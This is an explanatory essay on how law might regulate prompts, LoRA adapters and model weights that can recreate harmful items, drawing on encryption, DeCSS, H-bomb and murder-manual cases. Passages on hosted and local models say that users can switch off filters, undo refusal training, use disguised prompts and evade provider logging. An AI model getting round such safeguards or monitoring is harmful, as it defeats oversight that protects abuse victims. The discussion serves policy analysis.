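# Regulating the prompts, files and model weights that can recreate harmful items

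## How a harmful item can be remade from instructions

Laws against harmful objects have mostly worked by removing the object. Police seize an illegal gun, and a website takes down an abusive picture. This approach works less well when someone with the right instructions and an ordinary machine can make the item again at home. The instructions may be a line of text for an AI model, a design file for a 3D printer or a small file that lets an image model depict a new subject. The law is unsettled on whether governments can control such instructions and how much doing so would restrict free speech. This area of law grew out of older disputes over encryption software and weapon manuals.

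If a man uses AI to make a sexual image of a woman and posts it without her consent, she can report it to the platform. Since 19 May 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act has given platforms in the United States 48 hours after a report to remove such an image and any identical copies they know of. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty, with a possible penalty of $53,088 per violation (FTC, 2026). In the UK, the communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), gave platforms until 30 September to install software that recognises these images when someone uploads them again, or to prove that they have something equally effective. Fines there can reach 10% of global revenue. Even if every platform complies, the man still has an AI model on his own computer and the prompt saved in a text file. He can use them to make a new picture of the same woman that isn't in any platform's database.

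That story involves four things that also appear in cases involving guns and malicious software. The saved sentence is a recipe, meaning instructions specific enough to make a particular kind of item again. The AI model is a generator, a general-purpose tool that carries out the recipe. The picture is the artifact, and what the man does with it is the use.

| Stage | Abusive image | Gun part | Malicious program | What a law can do there |
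|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | Prompt or adapter | Design file | Prompt | Ban publishing, selling or possessing it |
| Generator | Image model | 3D printer | Language model | Make it check requests, or limit who can get it |
| Artifact | The picture | The printed part | The finished code | Order its removal, or ban possession |
| Use | Harassment, blackmail | A shooting | A break-in | Punish the offender, compensate the victim |

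When a law applies late in the chain, it is fairly certain that somebody has done wrong, but the victim has usually been hurt by then. A law on recipes applies earlier, when wrongdoing is much less certain. A gun file on a hard disk may never be printed, and its owner may be a researcher or a collector. The problem with regulating generators is breadth, since nearly everything people make with a 3D printer or an image model is lawful.

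### Prompts, weights and adapters

A prompt is the text, or sometimes the picture, that a user gives an AI model to get an output. The model consists largely of a very long list of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights through training, in which software repeatedly adjusts them using many examples until the model produces outputs similar to those examples. Diffusion models, a common type of image model, start from random noise and remove it in steps, with the prompt guiding each step.

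An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download and run. Many writers call these models "open-source" instead. The terms are not quite equivalent, because some open-weight models have licences that restrict their use, as the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil-liberties group, told the Commerce Department (CDT, 2024).

A prompt of 500 plain characters takes up about 500 bytes, while a model with six billion weights takes up about 12 gigabytes in a common format that uses two bytes per weight, or 24 million times as much. Six billion is the size of an open-weight image model that Alibaba released in November 2025. *Z-Image* (Alibaba's Z-Image Team, 2025) puts the computing cost of the model's whole training run at about $628,000 and reports that a fast version fits on a consumer graphics card with under 16 gigabytes of memory. Rival open models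 have 20 to 80 billion weights, which is too many for most home machines. The $628,000 excludes staff and failed experiments, and an ordinary offender could not afford even that. But he does not need to train a model, because the developer has already trained one and published its weights.

What he may want to change is the model's subject matter. A fine-tune is a model that somebody has trained further on extra data for that purpose. Done in full, fine-tuning produces a second complete set of weights as large as the first. Most hobbyists use a cheaper method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, and the small file that comes out of it is an adapter. Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute on adapters for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), set out the arithmetic. The method leaves each large grid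 of weights, *W*, as it was and learns a correction to it, Δ*W*, as the product of two thin grids:

Δ*W* = *BA*

Suppose *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows (a "rank" of 16), the two together hold 131,072 numbers, 128 times fewer. Rank 16 was the most common setting among the 63,288 shared image adapters that Africa and colleagues surveyed on one large hosting platform. When a user loads the adapter, the software adds the correction to the base weights at a strength the user chooses. Users can also load several adapters at once and combine their effects.

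Reported adapter sizes range from a few megabytes to about 252, small enough to fit on an old memory stick. Size depends on the rank and on how much of the base model the correction applies to. Africa and colleagues give a figure of a few megabytes per task. For image models, *LoRAShield* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives about 100 megabytes as typical, compared with more than 5 gigabytes for many full models. *MinT* (2026), a paper on running very large numbers of adapted language models, reports a measured file of about 252 megabytes for a base model of at least 8 gigabytes, and estimates that the same adapter at the lowest rank would take about 8 megabytes.

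Training an adapter costs almost nothing. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and gets them removed, reports in *Harm without limits* (2026) that 20 to 30 pictures of a child can be enough for a realistic likeness, and that training can take as little as 15 minutes on consumer hardware. Fifteen minutes would cost 50 cents even on a data-centre chip at $2 an hour, the rate the Alibaba team assumed.

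Adapters are awkward to cover in a statute because an adapter is a set of weights, like the base model, but works much more like a recipe. It adds one subject or style and does nothing without a compatible base model. A rule about "model weights" that ignores this difference could treat a 100-megabyte file with a single criminal purpose the same as a 12-gigabyte general tool. An adapter's purpose is also not always apparent. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) treats working out what an adapter was trained to produce, from the file alone, as an open research problem. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) points out that users of sharing sites such as Civitai and Hugging Face can combine and pass on adapters before anyone has inspected an output.

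### Copies and fresh outputs

The software that stops re-uploads relies on hash-matching. A hash is a short string of letters and numbers that a program computes from a file and that can be used to identify it. Analysts hash an illegal image once and add the hash to a list. Platforms then hash whatever their users upload and compare the result with the list, so nobody has to look at the image again. According to IWF's *All-time hash data*, the charity's list held 3,224,085 hashes at the end of 2025, after analysts added 317,101 that year.

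A cryptographic hash finds only exact copies, because any change to the file produces a different hash. Image platforms mostly want a perceptual hash, which depends on what the picture looks like. *CaseLinker* (2026) explains in a survey of police and platform tools that Microsoft's PhotoDNA, for example, still recognises an image after someone has resized it, cropped it or adjusted its colours. Ofcom means this looser kind of matching when it refers to catching "the same or similar versions" in *Platforms should use detection technology to stop spread of illegal intimate images* (2026). The American duty to remove "known identical copies" is narrower as worded.

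Neither kind of hash helps detect a picture that nobody has listed. A diffusion model begins from random noise, so the same prompt with different starting noise gives a different picture, such as one with a different pose or room. A person who also saves the starting noise and every setting can usually recreate the original picture, and a platform that holds its hash would then catch it, but offenders have no reason to reproduce a listed picture exactly. Some platforms add classifiers, programs that estimate whether an unfamiliar image is abusive. These can flag new material, though with errors, and Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that there is no public benchmark for how well they work on child abuse images.

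Hash-matching remains useful. Old images still circulate in huge numbers, and IWF describes AI-generated material as a relatively small but growing share of what its analysts handle. The duty to match hashes also changes what platforms do. According to Ofcom's *Enforcement programme* (2026), by 26 October 2026 the regulator had contacted 25 high-risk services and opened investigations into two providers of adult sites. Several services had begun to install a matching system, and several had blocked British visitors.

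Platforms have also tried hashing harmful models and adapters to block those files at upload. This has the same weakness as hashing the harmful items themselves. Kale and colleagues observe that a cryptographic hash detects exact copies of a model but misses copies with minor modifications, which anyone with the file can make.

### Hosted and local models

Where the generator runs matters as much as what it can make. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and users reach it over the internet. The provider receives every prompt and can refuse it, check the picture before delivering it, keep a record and close the account. It could even log everything its model produces. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by a large international group of experts, describes such logs as a way to identify newly generated content by comparison, and warns of technical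 shortcomings and privacy risks. Such a log would partly close the gap in hash-matching, because a new image would have a fingerprint as soon as it was made.

A local model runs on the user's own machine, with no company between the user and the model. Developers ship some open-weight image models with a safety filter, but Chen and colleagues note that users can switch the filter off. Kale and colleagues call content moderation "not feasible" in this setting and add that users can easily reverse the training that makes a model refuse.

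Some evidence suggests that offenders care about the difference between hosted and open-source models. IWF analysts have seen dark-web forums advise members against using hosted models to make abuse images, for fear that the provider would keep data and trace them. Some forums ban members who try. These observations come from particular communities and don't measure how common the behaviour is, and people who ignore the advice presumably talk about it less. Still, they suggest that a provider's ability to refuse requests and keep records deters at least the careful offenders. Those offenders may turn instead to open-source systems, which the same IWF report calls their tool of choice. Safeguards on hosted models can also fail, and Kale and colleagues describe text-to-image models as particularly vulnerable to disguised prompts.

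Legislators can require whoever hosts a model to screen requests. When a user runs the model locally, there is no host, so they can regulate only the developer who released the weights, the site that distributed the adapter and the user.

### What American courts ask

Most court decisions on instructions come from the United States, because the First Amendment forbids the government to abridge "the freedom of speech". Anyone who gets into legal trouble for posting a gun file or a program can argue that it is speech, and a judge then has to decide whether instructions of that kind count as speech.

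Lawyers distinguish between coverage, which is whether the First Amendment applies at all, and protection, which is whether covered speech wins against a particular law. A pamphlet is covered but a punch is not, however clearly it conveys anger. For computer code, a federal appeals court set out a five-factor test in a 2026 ruling on printable gun files. Speech that is covered still loses quite often at the protection stage.

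Much depends on how strictly the court reviews the law. A content-based law singles out speech for its subject or message, as a ban on leaflets about abortion would. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to such a law, which requires the government to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Most laws fail this test. A content-neutral law, such as a limit on loudspeakers at night, applies regardless of what the speaker says and gets intermediate scrutiny, which is less demanding. One form of intermediate scrutiny comes from *United States v. O'Brien*, a 1968 Supreme Court case about a man who burned his draft card. Under that test, a law stands if it serves a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression and burdens speech only incidentally and no more than necessary.

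Instructions fit badly into this scheme. A ban on gun files looks content-based because it singles out files by what they contain. The state will reply that it objects to what a printer does with the file, and would object just as much if no person could read it. Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, says the lower courts have mostly sided with the state. On his account, they have applied the *O'Brien* test to instructions for tax evasion, drug-making and murder for hire, and to software that defeats copy protection, though the Supreme Court has never squarely adopted the principle. Paradis argues for strict scrutiny of laws on language-model weights, so he had no obvious motive to concede this much about instructions. But the cases are less uniform than his account suggests. In the best-known dispute over a murder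 manual, the appeals court relied mainly on the publisher having knowingly helped a killer, rather than on *O'Brien*.

A prior restraint is a court order or licensing rule that stops speech before anyone has heard it, and American judges presume that it is unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused on this ground to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. If a file counts as speech, a government that requires a licence to post it is therefore in a weaker legal position than one that prosecutes afterwards.

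Outside the United States, courts seldom have to decide first whether instructions count as expression. The European Convention on Human Rights protects expression but lists grounds on which states may restrict it, so courts focus on whether a restriction is proportionate. Legislatures can then ban possession directly. According to IWF, South Korea made it a crime to possess or view sexually explicit deepfakes after a wave of abuse in its schools in 2024. The British government included in its Crime and Policing Bill an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool for generating child sexual abuse images. In the United States, by contrast, a federal district court has held that the Constitution may protect purely private possession even of AI-generated abuse images, though not their production.

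## Encryption programs and DVD-copying code in court

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the US State Department still kept encryption software on its Munitions List, along with tanks and body armour, so anyone who wanted to send it abroad needed a licence. By then academics and hobbyists were writing encryption programs and sharing them on the internet, and several of them sued the government. Their lawsuits gave rise to the slogan "code is speech", though the judges' rulings were much narrower than that.

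### A book and a disk

In February 1994 the engineer Philip Karn asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier. Part Five of the book prints source code, the form of a program that people write and read, for several encryption methods. The department said that the book was outside its jurisdiction, but that this answer did not cover two disks of code that readers could get from the author. Karn then submitted a disk containing the book's source code, and the department classed it as a "defense article". When he appealed, the U.S. State Department (1994) confirmed its decision.

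Karn sued, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against him in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996). Judge Charles Richey assumed for the sake of argument that the First Amendment covered the disk, at least where the code came with comments, which are notes for other programmers that computers ignore. The government said it wanted to stop foreign intelligence targets from hiding their messages, a reason unrelated to the ideas on the disk. Richey therefore found the rule content-neutral and upheld it under the *O'Brien* test.

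Karn's best argument was that foreigners could already get the code from the book or the internet, so it was hard to see what controlling the disk achieved. Richey declined to consider this. The President had decided that the spread of encryption products would harm the country, and Richey thought judges should not second-guess foreign policy. The ruling is therefore poor evidence that controlling the disk did any good, because the government never had to show that it did.

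Karn also complained that treating the book and the disk differently was arbitrary. But he had conceded that the printed code took more time and effort to use, since somebody had to type it in or scan it first, and Richey found that this justified the different treatment. Both sides agreed that even the code on the disk would not run until a user wrote some further instructions and translated the whole thing into a form the computer could execute. The legal distinction thus rested on how much work a user still had to do to get a working program. In 1997 an appeals court sent the case back to be reconsidered because the rules had changed during the appeal.

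### Bernstein and the cryptographers

Daniel Bernstein wrote his encryption program, Snuffle, as a doctoral student at Berkeley, partly to make fun of export rules that controlled encryption but not hash functions. Bernstein believed that anyone could build an encryption system out of a good hash function, which made the distinction absurd. Snuffle showed how in fewer than four printed pages. He left out the hash function, so the code could not encrypt anything until somebody supplied one.

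Daniel Bernstein asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish his encryption program, Snuffle, in any of three forms: an academic paper with equations, the source code, and a set of English instructions that followed the code line by line. The department said he needed a licence for all three. It conceded that the paper didn't need one only after he sued.

At the end of 1996 President Clinton moved regulation of non-military encryption to the Commerce Department, whose rules were little better for Bernstein. Posting encryption software on the internet counted as exporting it unless the author took steps to keep foreigners out. Officials decided each application based on whether the export was consistent with national security and foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide, but there was no deadline if they referred the application to the President. Applicants could not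 challenge a refusal in court. Printed source code stayed exempt, although the government reserved the right to control print that was easy to scan.

The federal appeals courts, called circuits, each cover one region, and their rulings bind only the courts in that region. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, ruled two to one for Bernstein. Judge Betty Fletcher's opinion relied heavily on evidence about how cryptographers work. They had told the court that they wrote their methods in source code because English was too vague, and because colleagues could then test a method by compiling the code. Compiling means translating source code into object code, the string of ones and zeros that a computer runs. Fletcher concluded that cryptographers use source code much as mathematicians use equations and economists use graphs.

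The government didn't really dispute this. It argued instead that source code differs from blueprints, recipes and how-to manuals because it can control a computer without conveying any information to the user. Fletcher answered that source code cannot control a computer until someone compiles it, and that programmers also write it for human readers. She thought it more important that the government's theory would let "one drop" of function override all constitutional protection. She wrote that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this could not give the government unlimited power to license what people say. People now do more or less what she described when they type or dictate requests to an AI model.

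The decision was still narrow. The court took no view on object code, because Snuffle contained none and nobody had offered evidence about how cryptographers might use it to express themselves. Fletcher wrote that much software is surely not expressive. She left open whether the rules were content-based, and therefore whether they faced strict or intermediate scrutiny. The court struck down a licensing system that lacked real standards for officials, a firm deadline and judicial review. A system with all three might have survived, since the opinion accepted that strict procedural safeguards can sometimes save a prior restraint. The court decided the question of the English instructions more easily, reasoning that if the government could not license the source code in this way, it could not license a plain-English translation of it either.

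Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He called encryption source code a "building tool" and thought exporting it was more like exporting a device than publishing an article. He acknowledged that academics, including Bernstein, sometimes show each other their code, but said most people who download an encryption program want to keep their messages private and could not read the code. He objected to invalidating the whole licensing system because of an unusual case. Fletcher replied that Bernstein had filed many expert statements on how often programmers use code to communicate, and the government had filed nothing in response. Fletcher was arguably describing cryptographers, while Nelson was describing most people who download encryption programs. Judge Myron Bright, who gave Fletcher her majority, wrote separately to say that Nelson had a point about the code's function.

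On 30 September 1999 the full Ninth Circuit voted to rehear *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) and withdrew the opinion in Bernstein's favor. The rehearing never took place. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, writes that the State Department settled and let Bernstein post his code, while a later court said the rehearing was withdrawn because the case had become moot. Either way, the best-known American ruling that code can be speech has no legal force, though other courts have cited it ever since.

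### Junger and the musical score

Peter Junger, who taught a course on computers and the law in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs fell under the export rules. It also told him that he could export a chapter of his textbook on paper, but that an electronic copy would need a licence if it contained controlled code, the same distinction the government had made between Karn's book and disk.

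The trial judge ruled against Junger because he thought what encryption code does overshadows anything it expresses. The Sixth Circuit reversed him in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). Chief Judge Boyce Martin compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. Nobody doubts that music is expression, and programmers use source code in the same way, so the court held that the First Amendment protects it.

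Martin used the word "protects", but he decided only that the First Amendment covers code, not whether the government's rule was valid. He wrote that a court should consider the code's function later in the analysis, when it weighs the government's reasons. At that stage he called for intermediate scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the harms it fears are "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rule will reduce them directly. The government could still prevail on national security grounds. Richey had required far less of the government in Karn's case, although both judges applied the same *O'Brien* line of cases.

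Martin's rule was also broader than Fletcher's, because it covered computer source code in general. Fletcher had relied on evidence that one profession uses source code to exchange ideas, and she confined her conclusion to encryption code used in that way. But Martin did not decide whether the export rules were constitutional. The government had amended them after the oral argument, so he sent the case back for the trial judge to consider the new version. As a result, none of the three encryption cases left a binding appeals ruling that the controls violated the First Amendment.

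### Code for a machine, a customer or a programmer

The courts in New York instead asked whom the code was for. Their first case concerned a currency trading system called Recurrence, which Anthony Vartuli and his company sold from 1989, first as a book and later as software. According to Stavin, in *CFTC v. Vartuli*, customers loaded market prices into a computer, and the program signalled when to buy or sell currency futures, which are contracts to trade a currency later at a fixed price. The company had not registered with the regulator as a trading adviser, and Vartuli argued that the First Amendment excused it.

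In September 2000 the Second Circuit rejected that argument in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli*, though it reversed part of the judgment against Vartuli on other grounds. Customers were supposed to follow the trading signals mechanically. A person still had to carry out the instructions, but the court saw little sign that the person was meant to think about them.

A year later the same court heard a case about DeCSS, a program that undid the encryption on DVDs. Film studios encrypted DVDs with the Content Scramble System, or CSS, which was meant to let only licensed players show the film. In 1999 a Norwegian teenager, Jon Johansen, and two people he had met online worked out how to undo it. Eric Corley, who published the hacker magazine *2600*, posted DeCSS with an article he wrote about it. Eight studios sued him under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 law that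 bans supplying tools designed to defeat copy protection. They did not have to prove that anyone had used Corley's copy to pirate a film. The trial court's injunction, as *Universal v. Corley* summarises it, barred Corley and his company from posting DeCSS and from knowingly linking to other sites that had it.

In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit distinguished three situations, which the Third Circuit set out in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), a dispute over gun files in which it reinterpreted these older decisions. The First Amendment never protects code that a programmer uses to give orders to a computer. When a programmer uses code to tell a customer what to do, as Vartuli did, protection depends on whether the message engages the customer's mind. Code that one programmer shows to another is speech, because the second programmer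 can learn from it.

Corley's posting fell into the last group, and here the court went further than Fletcher had, treating object code as speech too because some programmers can read it. The judges pointed out that a recipe is still speech even though it calls for an oven, and that the same is true of instructions that call for a computer.

Corley still lost, and the judges compared DeCSS to a skeleton key. They reasoned that a person may learn how CSS works by reading the code, but can also run it to open a DVD without learning anything, and having to click a mouse doesn't make that an exchange of ideas. The law applied to DeCSS because of what it could make a computer do, so the court treated the ban as content-neutral and upheld it under intermediate scrutiny. Corley argued that Congress could have protected films while restricting speech less, but the court answered that a content-neutral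 law does not have to use the least restrictive means available.

Corley published DVD-copying code on his website, next to a news story about it. An appeals court agreed that the code was speech but upheld a ban on his posting it. His defeat is a stronger precedent for regulating prompts, files and model weights than Bernstein's victory is against it, because only the Bernstein ruling has been withdrawn.

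### Kerr's padlock

Orin Kerr, an American law professor, criticized the Sixth Circuit's reasoning in *Junger* in an article published in 2000. He asked readers to imagine someone who has designed a new padlock and wants to explain how it works. The best way is to hand over a padlock and let the other person take it apart, so by the logic of *Junger* the padlock is an expressive means of exchanging ideas about padlocks. The same logic would cover robbing a bank, which is an excellent way to teach bank robbery. Kerr argued that if a thing is speech because it can convey information about itself, then everything is speech, and the line between speech and conduct disappears. Rozenshtein quotes the article at length in arguing that model weights are not generally speech.

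Kerr's objection is a good one against Martin, who asked little more than whether source code can carry ideas. It is weaker against Fletcher, who asked whether people in a particular field really do explain things to each other in source code and had ample evidence that they did. A locksmith could perhaps gather similar evidence about padlocks, so her test doesn't fully answer Kerr. But programmers also write comments, choose readable names and publish code in textbooks, while nobody makes padlocks mainly for other locksmiths to read. The comparison with a musical score is weaker than it first looks, because a score cannot do anything until a musician performs it, and the performance is expression too. The Third Circuit agreed with Kerr on this point.

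Martin had already given the obvious reply that a court can consider a program's function later. Corley's case supports him. The judges called DeCSS speech but still upheld the ban, and no virus-writer has gained a constitutional right to spread viruses as a result. This raises the question of why it matters when a judge considers function.

Whether the First Amendment covers a program determines who has to prove what. If the program isn't covered, the government needs hardly any reason to restrict it. If it is covered, the government must present evidence of harm and show that its rule will help. The difference is greatest for licensing, because officials routinely license dangerous equipment, but requiring a licence to speak is presumptively unconstitutional.

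Kerr worried that courts would end up subjecting ordinary regulation to constitutional review. The opposite worry is that a government could suppress a scientific publication merely by pointing out that it works. That was a real danger in Bernstein's case, where officials at first demanded a licence even for a paper full of equations. Courts have been slower to do what Kerr feared. Of the people in these five cases, only Bernstein got an appeals court to strike down a restriction on First Amendment grounds, and that ruling stood for less than five months.

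### What happened to the code

In 1997, while lawyers were arguing over the distinction between books and disks, the makers of PGP, a popular program for encrypting email, legally exported its source code as a set of printed books. Volunteers in Europe scanned the pages, corrected the errors and put a working version online. The extra effort that had impressed Richey took many people a good deal of time, but they only had to do it once, because everybody else could then download the result.

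The export rules had more effect on companies. American firms that sold web browsers in the 1990s shipped foreign customers a version with deliberately weak encryption because they could not easily get a licence to export stronger encryption. They lobbied hard against the rules and pointed out that foreign competitors faced no such limits.

In January 2000 the Commerce Department relaxed many of these restrictions. Anyone could now post publicly available encryption source code on the internet without waiting for approval if they emailed the government a copy or the web address. The AAUP, an association of American professors that had supported Junger in court, noted the change but said its concerns about academic freedom remained. The Sixth Circuit still described most encryption software in electronic form as subject to licensing.

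The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that represented Bernstein, credits his case with changing the rules. The case may well have helped, since officials knew they had lost once and might lose again before the full court. But industry lobbying and foreign competition also put pressure on officials to change the rules, and there is no good way to separate the effects of the three.

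Some export controls on encryption remain. People who publish source code for non-standard kinds of encryption must still send the email, though since 2021 those who publish standard kinds have not had to. Companies that sell encryption products must classify them under the export rules, and for some products they must file reports or wait for a government review. Exports to embargoed countries generally still need a licence. The controls now apply mainly to commercial products rather than published code, which is roughly the distinction Fletcher drew between encryption products and the flow of scientific ideas.

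After the studios began suing over DeCSS, the DVD-copying code, programmers set out to show that banning it meant banning an idea. A company called Copyleft printed the source code on T-shirts, and the body that licenses DVD encryption added the company to a lawsuit in California. The programmer Seth Schoen explained the method in a long poem in haiku. In 2001 Phil Carmody, a mathematics enthusiast, found a 1,401-digit prime number that, when written in binary and decompressed, becomes the source code of a DVD-decryption program. He chose a prime because mathematicians keep lists of large ones, and he hoped this would give them a reason to publish it.

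David Touretzky, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, collected such versions on a website and testified for Corley at the trial. He showed that an explanation of the method in ordinary English can contain the same information as the code. The injunction banned the code but not the English explanation, which made no sense to him. He acknowledged that if the two were equivalent, the injunction was either too broad or too narrow, and that his argument could not establish which.

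In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* (2000), the trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, compared the spread of DeCSS to an epidemic that passes from person to person, so that shutting down the original source does not stop it. Corley's side said this spread made an injunction pointless. Kaplan replied that if judges accepted the argument, anyone who feared an injunction would get as many other people as possible to break the law first.

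Widespread copying did defeat a court order in the California T-shirt case, which rested on trade secrets. A trade secret has to be secret, and DeCSS was already all over the internet by the time the industry asked for the order. In 2004 an appeals court therefore lifted the order against one of the people who had posted the code. American copyright law did not require secrecy, and Corley's injunction stood.

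A short recipe can therefore be put into new forms faster than bans can cover them. By 2001 two programmers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had written a DVD decryption program in fewer than 500 bytes, about the size of a long AI prompt. Nobody could do the same with 12 gigabytes of model weights, which are far too long to print on a shirt or turn into a readable poem. The shirts and haiku were also mostly a protest. People who wanted to copy a film downloaded a program, and a judge who bans the program makes it harder to find even if the poem stays up.

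The ban remained effective against companies. In 2004 a federal judge in California ordered 321 Studios to stop selling its DVD-copying software, and the firm closed that summer. In 2008 RealNetworks, a much larger firm, began selling a program that saved DVDs to a customer's hard disk and added further locks to the copies. Within days Judge Marilyn Hall Patel halted sales, and the following year she ordered that they stay halted until trial. Patel had earlier ruled for Bernstein in the district court and had gone further than Fletcher in calling code speech.

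VideoLAN, a French free-software project, still distributes a library that decrypts DVDs, but many versions of Linux leave it out, so users have to download it themselves. The studios could tolerate this because they were protecting a mass market, and most customers never bothered to get the library. Such an obstacle would be much less useful against a harm that a single determined person can cause.

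## Written instructions for killing, bombs and weapons

People write prompts for AI models in ordinary language, which is clearly a way of communicating, whereas the judges in the encryption cases had to decide whether code is one. That makes a prompt closer to a bomb-making manual than to Bernstein's program. American courts apply a separate body of law to manuals, which depends mostly on what the person who shared the instructions knew and wanted.

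### Advocacy and instruction

The First Amendment protects people who call for crime in general terms. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), which concerned a speech at a Ku Klux Klan rally, the Supreme Court held that a state may punish such advocacy only when the speaker means to produce imminent lawless action and the speech is likely to produce it.

This test protects a lot of speech. Five days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Ali Al-Timimi, a lecturer at an Islamic centre in Virginia, told a group of young men to leave the country, join the fighters abroad and train with a Pakistani militant group. Several of them went to its camps. A jury convicted Al-Timimi in 2005, and the judge sentenced him to life in prison. In January 2026 the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, ordered his acquittal on all the remaining charges. In *United States of America v. Ali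 Al-Timimi*, Judge Wynn (2026) explained that Al-Timimi had set no date and given no details of how to carry anything out, and noted that another appeals court had found even a three-week gap too long to count as imminent.

A manual rarely meets the *Brandenburg* test, because it explains how to commit a crime and leaves the timing to the reader. If that test were the only rule, a publisher could sell instructions for almost any crime. Courts avoid that result by treating help differently from advocacy. A person who helps a criminal on purpose is guilty of aiding and abetting, whether the help is a getaway car or an explanation, and no matter how soon the crime follows. According to Wynn, prosecutors must prove that the defendant helped, that he meant to bring about a particular crime and that somebody then committed it. Al-Timimi had encouraged the men, but his practical advice was too general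 to count as help.

### The hydrogen-bomb article

Aiding and abetting applies only after a crime, but in 1979 the US government tried to stop a set of instructions before publication. *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to secret documents and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. He wanted to show that official secrecy was stifling debate about nuclear weapons. The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about weapon design even when a private citizen has worked it out himself.

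Judge Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, issued a temporary order on 9 March and an injunction later that month against publication of a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb. He accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes heavy industry and a team of skilled scientists. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. According to Time's *A judge uses "prior restraint"*, Warren said that wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe First Amendment rights, while wrongly ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

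This way of weighing mistakes is persuasive but hard to limit, because even a tiny chance of a large enough harm will outweigh any loss of free speech. Warren also gave little weight to whether the ban would work. The magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, told MPR (1979), Minnesota's public radio network, that a Milwaukee newspaper had sent a reporter to research the subject in public libraries. Knoll could not say whether the reporter had got it right, because the injunction also stopped him from confirming or denying what others published.

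The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, arguing that the article's three key concepts were already public, according to the Western District of Wisconsin's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). He refused. That September, a Madison newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had been collecting information about the bomb. The letter covered much of the same material as the article. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* recounts that the government then dropped its case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. No appeals court ever ruled on whether the injunction was lawful. As far as anyone knows, no country has built a hydrogen bomb with Morland's help, but a country that had would probably keep it secret.

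### The murder manual

On 3 March 1993 James Perry murdered a woman in Maryland, her disabled eight-year-old son and the boy's nurse. The boy's father had hired Perry, hoping to inherit the boy's $2 million injury settlement. Perry owned *Hit Man*, a 130-page manual for contract killers published by Paladin Press, and had followed it closely, from finding a client to getting rid of the gun. The victims' families sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders.

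Paladin wanted a ruling on the First Amendment before any trial, so it accepted that it had meant to attract and assist criminals, that it had known and intended that they would use its books to plan and carry out contract killings, and that it had assisted Perry. The trial judge still ruled for Paladin. In his view, *Hit Man* taught people how to murder but did not incite them to do it, so *Brandenburg* protected it.

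The Fourth Circuit reversed him in November 1997. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.*, Judge Luttig (1997) wrote that *Brandenburg* protects abstract argument, but that a step-by-step guide to murder is practical help. He relied on earlier criminal cases about mail-order instructions for making drugs, seminars on evading tax and a computer program for recording illegal bets. In the betting case, the Ninth Circuit, which later ruled for Bernstein, held that the program was too closely involved in the crime to have First Amendment protection, even though the defendants had distributed it widely. That decision is a useful precedent for anyone who wants to regulate software made for a criminal purpose.

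Luttig suggested that when a speaker or publisher addresses a large general audience, the First Amendment may require proof that they wanted to help criminals, rather than merely knew or could foresee that some reader would misuse the information. He did not have to decide the point, because Paladin had conceded that it wanted to help criminals. Paladin tried to take this back, saying it had only meant that it knew some buyers would be criminals, but Luttig held it to the original wording. He added that a jury could infer the publisher's purpose from the book itself, which calls itself an instruction book on murder and encourages readers to commit it.

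The Supreme Court declined to hear Paladin's appeal, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, which tracks media law. Paladin settled in May 1999, shortly before the trial. The families received several million dollars, and Paladin stopped selling the book. No jury decided whether Perry had needed the book, or whether a publisher that conceded nothing would have been liable. As with the DVD software, the lawsuit ended a company's sales, but the material remained easy to find online. The Berkman Center's *Crime-Facilitating Speech*, notes from a later talk at Harvard by the law professor Eugene Volokh, reports that a Google search turned up about eight copies.

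### The federal crime of teaching bomb-making

While the families' case was under way, Congress was considering a criminal law on bomb-making instructions. At its request, the Department of Justice (1997) studied the subject and reported that anyone who wanted detailed instructions could easily get them from reference books, underground publishers and the internet. The department thought Congress could punish people who spread such information in order to help criminals, but warned that a law must leave legitimate publishing and teaching alone. The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) describes how First Amendment concerns helped to delay the bill, which took three Congresses to pass, and how the department's report strengthened the case for it.

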